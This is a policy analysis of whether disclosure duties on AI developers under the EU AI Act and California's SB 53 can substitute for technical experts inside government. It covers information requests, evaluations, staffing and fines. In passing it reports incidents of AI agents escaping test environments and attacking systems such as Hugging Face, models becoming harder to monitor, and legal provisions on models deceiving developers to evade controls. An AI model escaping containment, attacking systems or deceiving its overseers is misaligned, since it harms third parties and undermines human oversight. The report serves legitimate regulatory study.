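# Can Compelled Disclosure by AI Developers Replace Technical Expertise Inside Government?

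## What is compelled disclosure, and why might it stand in for expert staff?

Compelled disclosure is a legal duty on a company to give information, or access to its product, to a public body or to the public. American lawmakers have long favoured it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) refer to hundreds of state and federal disclosure laws, covering matters from securities to health and safety. More recently, legislators have imposed disclosure duties on companies that develop AI models. The European Union's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks), and California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced models.

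A submission is anything a developer hands over under a duty of this kind. The question is whether a steady supply of submissions reduces the technical expertise a government needs among its own staff, or whether submissions are of little use without experts to read them. In-house expertise here means government employees who can themselves design, run, interpret and criticise technical tests of AI systems. Legal knowledge of the AI Act is not enough to meet this definition.

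Submissions come in four common forms. Documents describe how the developer built the model, what data went into it and how the company manages risk. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training datasets, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar duty in the EU's AI Act. Evaluation results report how a model did on tests of what it can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws. Incident reports describe things that went wrong, much as makers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Model access lets outsiders test the model directly, with anything from ordinary queries to inspection of its internals. The European Commission can demand documents and, if they prove insufficient, evaluate the model itself,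 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

These forms of disclosure require very different amounts of work from the recipient. A non-specialist can follow most of an incident report, but model access is useless to an office where nobody can write a test.

Guha and colleagues use "disclosure" only for information that goes to the public, and call a duty to inform a government agency "registration". Compelled disclosure as defined above includes both, so their remarks on registration are also relevant, including a warning that developers may make claims that only an in-depth audit can check.

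### Missing facts and missing skill

Suppose someone buys a used car from a private seller. The seller knows that the engine has been losing power for months, and the buyer does not. This is an information asymmetry, and a law could narrow it by making the seller hand over the full service file. The seller complies, and the file contains a compression test with readings of 150, 150, 95 and 150 for the four cylinders. It has no record of a new timing belt, which this engine needs every 60,000 miles, and the car has done 80,000. A mechanic would have spotted from the file that one cylinder is failing and the belt could snap, but the buyer misses both problems and drives the car home. This is the expertise gap, which means having the facts without being able to judge what they mean or what is missing from them.

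An AI regulator can lack information that the developer has, lack the expertise to interpret it, or both. The developer knows what it trained the model on, which tests it ran and which it skipped, and a law can force it to disclose much of this. But the agency may still be unable to tell a worrying test result from a harmless one. Anyone who thinks disclosure can replace expert staff assumes that missing information causes most of the harm and missing expertise causes little.

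### The case for substitution

The strongest argument for relying on compelled disclosure instead of expert staff starts from the fact that developers have the information that matters. The law can make them give it to the government at their own expense, and the threat of fines for false or incomplete answers keeps them reasonably honest. On this view, a small office of generalists can then handle the disclosures without building its own laboratory. Guha and colleagues do not endorse this conclusion, but their account of why disclosure appeals to lawmakers contains most of the argument for it.

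The first reason to rely on disclosure is that it costs the agency less. The developer has already trained the model, run its tests and kept its logs, and an agency would need engineers, computing power and time to reproduce any of this. A disclosure duty requires the company to collect, store and publish the information. The agency can start with very little regulatory infrastructure, at least compared with a licensing scheme, which would require it to define the licences and decide who gets one.

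Regulators also need less technical knowledge to write a disclosure duty than to write technical rules. Technical rules must set specific standards that a company can apply in practice, which requires understanding the technology well, while a disclosure duty can ask for everything "relevant" or "material". Guha and colleagues call disclosure "forgiving of regulatory unfamiliarity", and add that its drafters need not grasp the finer points of how companies develop large language models. A duty to report whatever is material also suits a fast-moving field, because it still fits next year's model when a detailed rule may not. However, it leaves the developer to decide what is material.

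The third advantage is political, since disclosure requirements are easier to pass than bans. Guha and colleagues give the example of police use of facial recognition. A ban needs broad agreement among lawmakers that the harms outweigh the benefits, whereas requiring police departments to disclose their use of it needs agreement only that the public ought to know. But this advantage has no bearing on whether an agency can use the information it receives, and a law that passes because nobody objects to it can easily leave an agency with many disclosures and no staff able to assess them.

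Incident reports are the best support for the idea that disclosure can stand in for expert staff. Guha and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful events involving AI, partly because it would need only limited technical and institutional capacity. If several companies report the same kind of failure in the same quarter, an official can see the pattern even if they couldn't have predicted any of the failures.

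The government need not be the main reader of disclosures. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argue that corporate filings turn a company's private knowledge into facts that others can check, and that auditors, banks, journalists and courts then use those facts to keep most firms honest. But they focus on commercial risks that matter to investors, and they deliberately keep stories of runaway superintelligence out of company filings. Their argument is weaker for the dangers that most worry safety regulators, because a bank's analysts have the motive and training to test a revenue figure but have neither for testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

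### How hard is it to hire?

All this would matter less if governments could recruit the engineers they wanted. Guha and colleagues cite a figure of less than one per cent for the share of new AI PhDs who went into public service in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that by 2024 the share in the United States and Canada had risen only to 1.96 per cent, or nine people, from a low of 0.7 per cent in 2021. Nearly 63 per cent of the 2024 cohort went into industry.

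New PhDs are a narrow measure because agencies also recruit people in mid-career, but the European Union's experience also suggests that governments struggle to hire AI experts. The unit of the Commission's AI Office that oversees the most capable models had between 35 and 37 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and two other articles. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the likely need at more than 150 and attributes slow recruitment largely to rigid EU pay scales, which have to compete with private AI salaries. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on reporting by Politico, adds that the unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 to the end of 2025.

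The British evidence is more encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's column *AI oversight*. Its annual budget is about £66 million, against $10 million for its American counterpart. EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026) reports that hundreds of people applied for two senior AI posts at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. That figure counts applications, not hires, and doesn't show how many of the applicants could test a frontier model.

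In the United States, hiring procedures seem to matter as well as pay. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* reports that roughly 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in government work through the non-profit Tech Talent Project, according to Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs it. She said agencies can lose candidates to other employers during long hiring and security checks. Agencies also lose existing staff. One research group at the US tax authority told congressional auditors that 63 employees who had worked on AI, full time or part time, left in 2025.

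The shortage of technical staff is real, but a fair part of it comes from budgets and hiring rules that governments set themselves. An agency that cannot recruit engineers has good reason to want companies to do the work, but it also lacks the engineers to read what the companies send. Guha and colleagues regard the skills gap as a serious threat to every form of AI regulation, including disclosure.

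### What an agency still has to know

One objection to treating disclosure as a cheap option is that an agency must know what to ask for, which is hard without AI expertise or some prior view of the systems companies are building. The agency must also be able to verify the information it receives.

Guha and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a 2020 executive order that told US federal agencies to publish inventories of their own uses of AI. Before the order, a team of about thirty Stanford students had needed more than a year to compile such a list, because officials across hundreds of agencies had very different ideas of what AI is. When agencies did it themselves, at most half of those with demonstrable uses published an inventory. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning of travellers as AI, and added the system to its public inventory only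 after academics pointed out the omission. New York City had the same problem of definition, and officials there worried that the city's rules on automated decisions "would apply to every calculator and Excel document". Low priority, as well as lack of skill, may explain some of the federal failure. The customs case is harder to explain that way, since the omission was found only because outsiders already knew about the system.

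Guha and colleagues say that finding misstatements and omissions in disclosures takes auditors or internal whistleblowers, and that agencies that want accurate disclosures often have to resort to the heavier regulation that disclosure was meant to avoid. They concede that a disclosure law can omit verification, but ask whether unreliable disclosures are useful.

Unlike the seller in the used-car example, an AI developer sometimes lacks the information too. Federal guidelines ask developers of algorithmic systems to outline potential impacts, but Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can foresee which impacts are likely or how large they will be. Researchers also have little consensus on how to measure whether a model's workings are interpretable. A legal duty can make developers share what they know, but when nobody has the information, someone has to do the research to find it.

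The article takes three tests of a useful disclosure from the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who say it should be understandable, actionable and verifiable. The tests were developed for disclosures to consumers, and they change somewhat when the recipient is an agency.

Consumers can understand a disclosure when it uses plain language and a standard format, or when it reaches them through an intermediary such as a doctor. Whether an agency can understand one depends on its staff, so one regulator may easily follow eighty pages of test methodology that another can't.

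Information is actionable when it bears on a decision the recipient has to make. Fuel economy figures help a buyer choose between two minivans but do little for one deciding between a minivan and a two-seater. Guha and colleagues therefore prefer disclosures about how a model performs to disclosures about how its developer built it, because researchers still poorly understand how design choices shape behaviour. They cite a language model that Meta trained on carefully curated scientific papers but that still produced false science. An agency also needs the legal power to act on what it learns.

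A claim is verifiable if somebody can check it, though not necessarily the person who relies on it. Descriptions of training data are hard to verify. Shen and colleagues observe that querying a finished model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, and that data workers or vendors who know such statements are false may have to be the ones who push for checks.

*Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, predicts that regulators' jobs will be easier when more information about AI systems is available. The same passage recommends funding capacity inside the federal government.

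### Six tasks

Whether disclosure can replace expertise has to be considered separately for each thing a regulator does with a submission, because these tasks require different amounts of skill. The breakdown below is this report's way of organizing the question and does not come from a statute or article.

1. **Decide what to ask for.** Before any developer sends anything, someone must settle which facts bear on the risk, in what detail and in what form.
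2. **Understand it.** The reader has to be able to say what a reported test measured and under what conditions.
3. **Notice omissions.** Someone must compare the submission with what a careful developer would have tested or recorded, and ask about the holes.
4. **Check its truth.** The agency, or someone it trusts, has to establish independently that what the developer reported is what happened.
5. **Judge whether the risk is acceptable.** This means weighing the evidence against a legal standard and against the benefits, which is partly a technical matter and partly a political one.
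6. **Act on the judgment.** The agency must order a change, impose a fine, open an investigation or leave the developer alone, and be able to defend the choice.

Shen and colleagues find that disclosure policy on training data fails at several of these points. Laws require information that does not serve their stated aim, nobody ensures the answers are accurate, and the answers have little effect on what developers do.

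Their work also shows why noticing omissions and checking truth need separate entries. If a developer hands over a sample of documents and says that it trained its model on them, a tester can look for evidence by comparing the probability the model assigns to those documents with the probability it assigns to similar ones from outside the training set. If the developer says that its list of training data is complete, the tester must first think of something that might be missing, and Shen and colleagues consider this kind of check very difficult without knowing which data to look for.

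## What can the EU demand from AI developers, and who reads the answers?

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission some of the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over advanced AI, according to Christoph (2026), *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If disclosure duties can replace expert staff anywhere, the EU is a likely place. Developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office on 2 August 2026. Its full powers over models already on the market before August 2025 start a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

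### From documentation to fines

Article 53 of the Act covers every developer of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains that the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of total computing). Each developer must keep what the Commission's *General FAQ* describes as "technical documentation about the model, including details of the development process", and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also inform companies that build products on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish what the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) calls a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

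Annex XI of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. The developer must state which tasks it intends the model for, how and when it released the model, and how large the model is. It must also explain its training methods and main design choices, say where the training data came from and how it selected them, and report the computing power and energy used in training. Nearly all of this stays in the developer's files until the AI Office asks for it. The list saves officials some work and reduces the skill they need to decide what to ask for, because its drafters have already decided what a regulator should be able to see from every developer. This holds at least until changes in the technology make the list outdated.

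Article 55 adds duties for models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example from models that help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or that act outside human control. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold, and the Commission is reviewing that figure. Developers of these models must notify the Commission. They must also assess and reduce the risks. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, this includes "performing model evaluations, reporting serious incidents, and ensuring adequate cybersecurity". Their documentation must cover the methods and results of their evaluations, and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

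The Act says little about how to do any of this. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to demonstrate compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Christoph points out that the Commission has promised companies outside the Code more information requests and more detailed ones.

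A company that signs the safety and security chapter must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report when it releases a model with systemic risk. The report describes the model's design and abilities, how the developer trained it, how the developer expects people to use it, and which requests it should refuse. To justify the release, the developer must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin is left, and what change in circumstances would undermine that reasoning. The report also covers how the developer identified the risks, what its evaluations found, and which safeguards it put in place. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of test inputs and the model's outputs. It must also attach reports from outside evaluators or explain why it used none, and update the whole report when its reasoning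 materially changes.

This goes well beyond a questionnaire, and somebody in Brussels has to be able to understand it. A generalist can confirm that every part is there, but the random samples are harder to interpret. Suppose one of them records a model trying and failing to break into a test server. The failure is reassuring if the model lacked the ability, but much less so if the testers gave it a faulty tool or cut it off after ten minutes. Only a reader who has run such tests is likely to notice the difference.

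Article 91 lets the AI Office ask developers for existing documents and any further information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself. According to Christoph, it can do so if the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel of independent experts raises an alert about a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an API (the interface that lets software send queries to a model) or by other technical means, including source code. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes a draft regulation on these evaluations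 that extended access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and to the infrastructure it runs on. The final regulation, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, also contains "detailed arrangements for involving independent experts". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained the power to evaluate models.

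Under Article 93, when the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply, to add safeguards or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

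Article 101 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion. The same cap applies to a developer that ignores an information request or refuses access to its model, as Mondaq correctly reports. Christoph gives a lower cap of €7.5 million or 1 per cent for these offences, but those figures come from Article 99, which punishes misleading answers to national authorities. The difference matters because the case for substitution depends on penalties large enough to keep submissions honest.

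### The first requests

The Commission used Article 91 within a month. The AI Office probably sent its first requests on Monday 24 August 2026, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, so he was close to the recipients, and his date fits two reports from 26 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported a spokesman's statement that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, which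 must be too late. The error probably arose because Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) records.

The requests came in two sets. One, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 recipients, according to both Euractiv and Mondaq. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. An official can check either by looking at the developer's website or the Commission's correspondence. But many of the developers that had published something gave only sketchy information, and deciding whether a summary is "sufficiently detailed" takes more judgment than checking whether one exists.

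The other set concerned safety and security, and went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission left out others because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how these companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after its public release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but AWP, a Swiss news agency, later identified OpenAI and Anthropic. The documents were headed "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too.

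Two incidents that summer made the safety questions urgent. In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office sent its requests to the two companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

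By early November the companies had replied to the first requests and the AI Office was analysing the answers. On Friday 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time specifically about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported the reasons Virkkunen gave four journalists in Lisbon. She said the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

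Incident reports had seemed the easiest submissions for generalists to use. But in the first serious test of the reporting duty, a pattern was hard to see, partly because Brussels lacked engineers and partly because the reports left out some facts, which the developers may not have had. The Commission learned of some of these omissions from newspapers. Officials can use newspapers without technical staff inside government, but newspapers miss any incident that nobody leaks or announces.

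The answers to the follow-up questions also vary in how much expertise they take to assess. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Any official can read a count of incidents or affected countries. To judge whether a company's revised safeguards would have stopped the July attack, or whether a model has become harder to monitor, an official needs to know how monitoring works and how it fails.

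KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission had by then sent each company two requests, and that the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg dates the questions about the incidents to October, but Virkkunen spoke on the record and named the Friday. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. More than three months after the first letters, the Commission was still publicly at the Article 91 stage, with no fine and no announced investigation.

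### Which steps could a lawyer carry out alone?

The table below matches each step of the chain to the six tasks and gives an estimate of how much of that step a capable lawyer with no technical training could do.

| Step | Tasks it involves | What a lawyer could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and training summary (Article 53) | Understand; notice omissions | Confirm that the documents exist and cover each required heading |
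| Systemic-risk duties and model report (Article 55 and the Code) | Understand; notice omissions; judge the risk | Check notifications, signatures and deadlines |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Decide what to ask for; notice omissions | Draft and send it, and pursue late or blank replies |
| Commission evaluation (Article 92) | Check the truth | Order access and settle the terms with the company |
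| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Judge the risk; act | Order a missing document, or negotiate the wording of a commitment |
| Fines (Article 101) | Act | Run nearly all of the procedure |

Lawyers can do more of the work than a sceptic about disclosure might expect. The Act has bright-line rules throughout, meaning requirements whose breach is plain without technical judgment, such as the duty to publish a training summary. Fine proceedings involve written observations on preliminary findings, access to the file, confidentiality and limitation periods, all of which are lawyers' work. A lawyer could have drafted the copyright requests of August 2026 alone, and those probably account for most of the letters.

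Some of the hardest questions so far have also been legal. Bloomberg notes that the AI Act exempts research activities, and the summer's incidents happened during internal tests. Its sources say the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which obliges developers to assess and reduce risks from developing their models as well as selling them. Engineering expertise would not settle whether the exemption covers these incidents.

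Technical judgment is hard to avoid when the Commission moves from one step to the next. Before it can evaluate a model because a company's answers are insufficient, an official has to judge them insufficient. This is simple when the company has left a question blank, but much harder when it has sent two hundred pages of plausible test results, because the official must know what a good answer would have contained. Moving from an evaluation to corrective measures requires a finding that the developer has broken the rules or that a serious systemic risk exists, and the second finding is also largely technical. A lawyer working alone could therefore punish silence and missing paperwork, but would struggle to act against a developer that files everything on time and describes a dangerous model as safe.

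Even a correct number may not settle whether a risk is acceptable. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object-detection system that is right 99 per cent of the time. That may be good enough for a security camera that sends alerts, but it is unacceptable for a driverless car detecting pedestrians. Judging this takes someone who understands the measurement working with someone who understands the law and the setting. This suggests that the work needs a mixed team, and that engineers alone would do badly too.

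### Who works at the AI Office?

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38, roughly the size that Stan gave for the unit overseeing the most capable models. The breakdown is by team, not profession, so the share of staff who can design and run a test of an AI model is uncertain. It would be 26 per cent if everyone on the safety team could do this and nobody else could. But some of that team presumably do policy or administrative work, and other teams may include engineers, so the true share could be higher or lower.

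The Commission also proposed 38 new enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, according to Soares. AP's less careful report on 31 July said the EU was expanding the office by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies, which sounds as though they were about to start work. The new posts are in addition to the 38 people already in the safety team. The Commission wants the new employees to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks", which could describe case handlers as well as engineers.

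Outside groups think the office has too few staff. Christoph cites a study by Pour Demain, a non-profit that works on AI policy, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the office's few enforcement staff should concentrate on the small number of developers with the most capable models. Both organisations campaign for stronger enforcement, so one would expect them to ask for more staff. But the office's workload has also grown. It now supervises AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and some systems inside very large online platforms. Mondaq says the office can interview people and inspect premises in these cases. It also runs channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. Much of this work is not technical, but the same small staff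 has to do it.

National authorities are unlikely to fill the gap. They enforce the Act for most AI systems that companies build on top of models, and can ask the AI Office to request information about a model on their behalf. Landa-Oregi and colleagues, at a research institute in Luxembourg, write that these authorities have "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment depending on the country". They are writing about the supervised trial schemes that each country must set up, and they draw on their experience of providing AI testing services rather than on a survey. Still, their observation suggests that authorities in some countries might be unable to assess submissions if the AI Office simply passed them on.

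The office is buying some expertise. A European Commission help page for the AI Act refers to a call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety, one part of which covers evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser, and he will help test and evaluate models, among other duties. A contractor can build a test that the office lacks the staff to build, but the office still has to write the contract's specification and decide whether the finished test is any good. Those jobs are smaller than building the test but need some of the same knowledge.

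The Commission is also building its own secure test environments. It does not want to rely only on what developers tell it when it assesses the most advanced models, according to the German trade publication etailment, which relays a report by the technology site heise. The Commission is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the plan but has not said which models it will test or when.

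### Why is the Commission hiring as well?

The Commission is asking for staff posts, paying for technical help and building test facilities while it sends out its first compulsory requests for information. If disclosure could fully replace expertise, a regulator with the Commission's powers would probably need few technical staff and no laboratory. The Commission's efforts to build expertise are therefore evidence against full replacement, but there are several reasons not to read too much into them.

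The hiring alone is weak evidence. Public bodies often ask for more staff, and a new enforcement role is a good time to do so. The Act also gives the Commission the power to evaluate models, so it would need somewhere to run the evaluations even if it had no doubts about the submissions. The public description of the 38 posts also doesn't include how many will go to engineers.

The test environments are stronger evidence, because the stated reason for them is that the Commission does not want to depend on developers' word. The Act's design points the same way, since it includes a power to evaluate models when developers' answers to questions fall short. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about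 computing power and evaluation results. These groups have campaigned for tougher rules, but they describe the duties accurately, because under Article 55 the developer tests its own model, and under the Code it writes the justification for releasing it.

Disclosure might still reduce the number of experts a government needs without removing the need for them. Thirty-eight people could not train the models they oversee or repeat every test that developers run, but they may be able to read model reports, pick out the few doubtful claims and test those. The UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, has a much larger technical staff. The AI Office may need fewer people because it can compel disclosure, but the difference could equally reflect its trouble with recruitment. The two bodies also do different work, as the British institute does not enforce a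 law. A fairer test will come when the AI Office has to decide, from the replies it received in November, whether the companies' new safeguards are adequate.

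## What does California's SB 53 ask the state to understand?

California's SB 53 gives officials far less to do than the EU's AI Act does. The European Commission can question a developer, test its model and order changes, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe how they manage their worst risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It omits most of the steps that call for engineers, so it is a good test of whether generalists can run a disclosure law.

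The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), written just before the bill passed, the law is meant to prevent catastrophic risks, which are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

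### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

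All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need to include little more than basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

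Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which leads California's disaster response. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The committee considered the summaries important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. The July attack on Hugging Face, which began in internal testing, suggests the committee was right.

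Developers must also report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to OES has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

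Finally, the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

### Deadlines and judgments

The table below separates the parts of each duty that a non-specialist could enforce from the parts that need technical judgment.

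| Duty | What a non-specialist can check | What needs technical judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Whether it is online, covers the required topics and has had its yearly review | Whether the company's thresholds and safeguards would catch a dangerous model |
| Transparency report | Whether it appeared by the release date with every required item | Whether the assessments were sound and the summary reflects them fairly |
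| Internal-use summaries | Whether they arrived on schedule | How serious the reported risk is, and what the summary leaves out |
| Incident reports | Whether they arrived in time and contain the four required items | Whether an event qualified, and whether the explanation is plausible |
| Ban on false statements | Whether a claim contradicts the company's own records | Whether a mistaken claim about a model was reasonable |

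An official could do much of this with a calendar and a checklist. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to that kind of enforcement before the bill passed. They called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and asked the state to concentrate on material failures. That focus might be fairer to companies, but it would direct enforcement toward breaches the state may not be able to prove at all, instead of those it can prove without engineers.

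Even a missing document is hard for the state to notice if it doesn't know that the developer had to publish one. The committee's list of duties does not include registration. Revenue is fairly easy to establish, but a developer may not reveal how much computing power it used for a model. The largest companies are well known, so this gap mainly concerns newcomers and companies near the threshold. Estimating how much computing power they used is a technical job.

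Incident reporting is also harder to enforce than its deadlines suggest, because the developer must first decide that a reportable incident has happened. Late amendments narrowed several categories of critical safety incident to cases where someone is harmed, which are easy to recognise. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

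The Hugging Face attack caused no reported deaths or injuries, so under this wording it would probably count only as deception, if it counts at all. OpenAI would be the first to decide whether the agents had deceived it, whether the test they escaped from was designed to make them do so, and whether the episode made a catastrophe more likely. If a developer concludes that an event does not qualify, OES receives no report, and an official would need a tip from elsewhere and some technical understanding to challenge the decision.

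The ban on false statements is the law's strongest safeguard and its hardest part to enforce. Suppose a company publicly claims that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. If its own scientists had found the opposite, a lawyer could win the case with their emails. But if the company ran a weak test, found nothing and believed the result, the state would have to show that relying on the test was unreasonable, which means showing what a competent test would have looked like.

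Employees can supply some of the missing expertise. The law protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General. An employee may quickly explain a problem that an official would have struggled to find. But the September 2025 amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover outside testers and auditors, who are among the people most likely to notice a poor test.

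### A standard that developers write for themselves

The law does not describe a reasonable test, which makes it harder for the state to call a developer's test unreasonable. The committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an article from Stanford Law School, criticises the law for neither prescribing tests nor stopping a company from releasing a model that fails the tests it chose for itself. The article also gives the law an average of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles of AI oversight. That score depends heavily on the author's choice of principles, but the lack of a standard is clear from the law itself.

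SB 53 holds each company to its own framework instead of a public standard, and failing to follow that framework is a breach. This helps generalists, because lawyers are used to comparing what a company promised with what it did. It also gives companies a reason to promise little. An earlier version of the bill, in the text history on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final law requires them to describe how they "approach" a list of topics, so a vague framework is easier to write and harder to break.

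The first well-known complaint under the law concerned this kind of wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as posing a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, for example to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law because it did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

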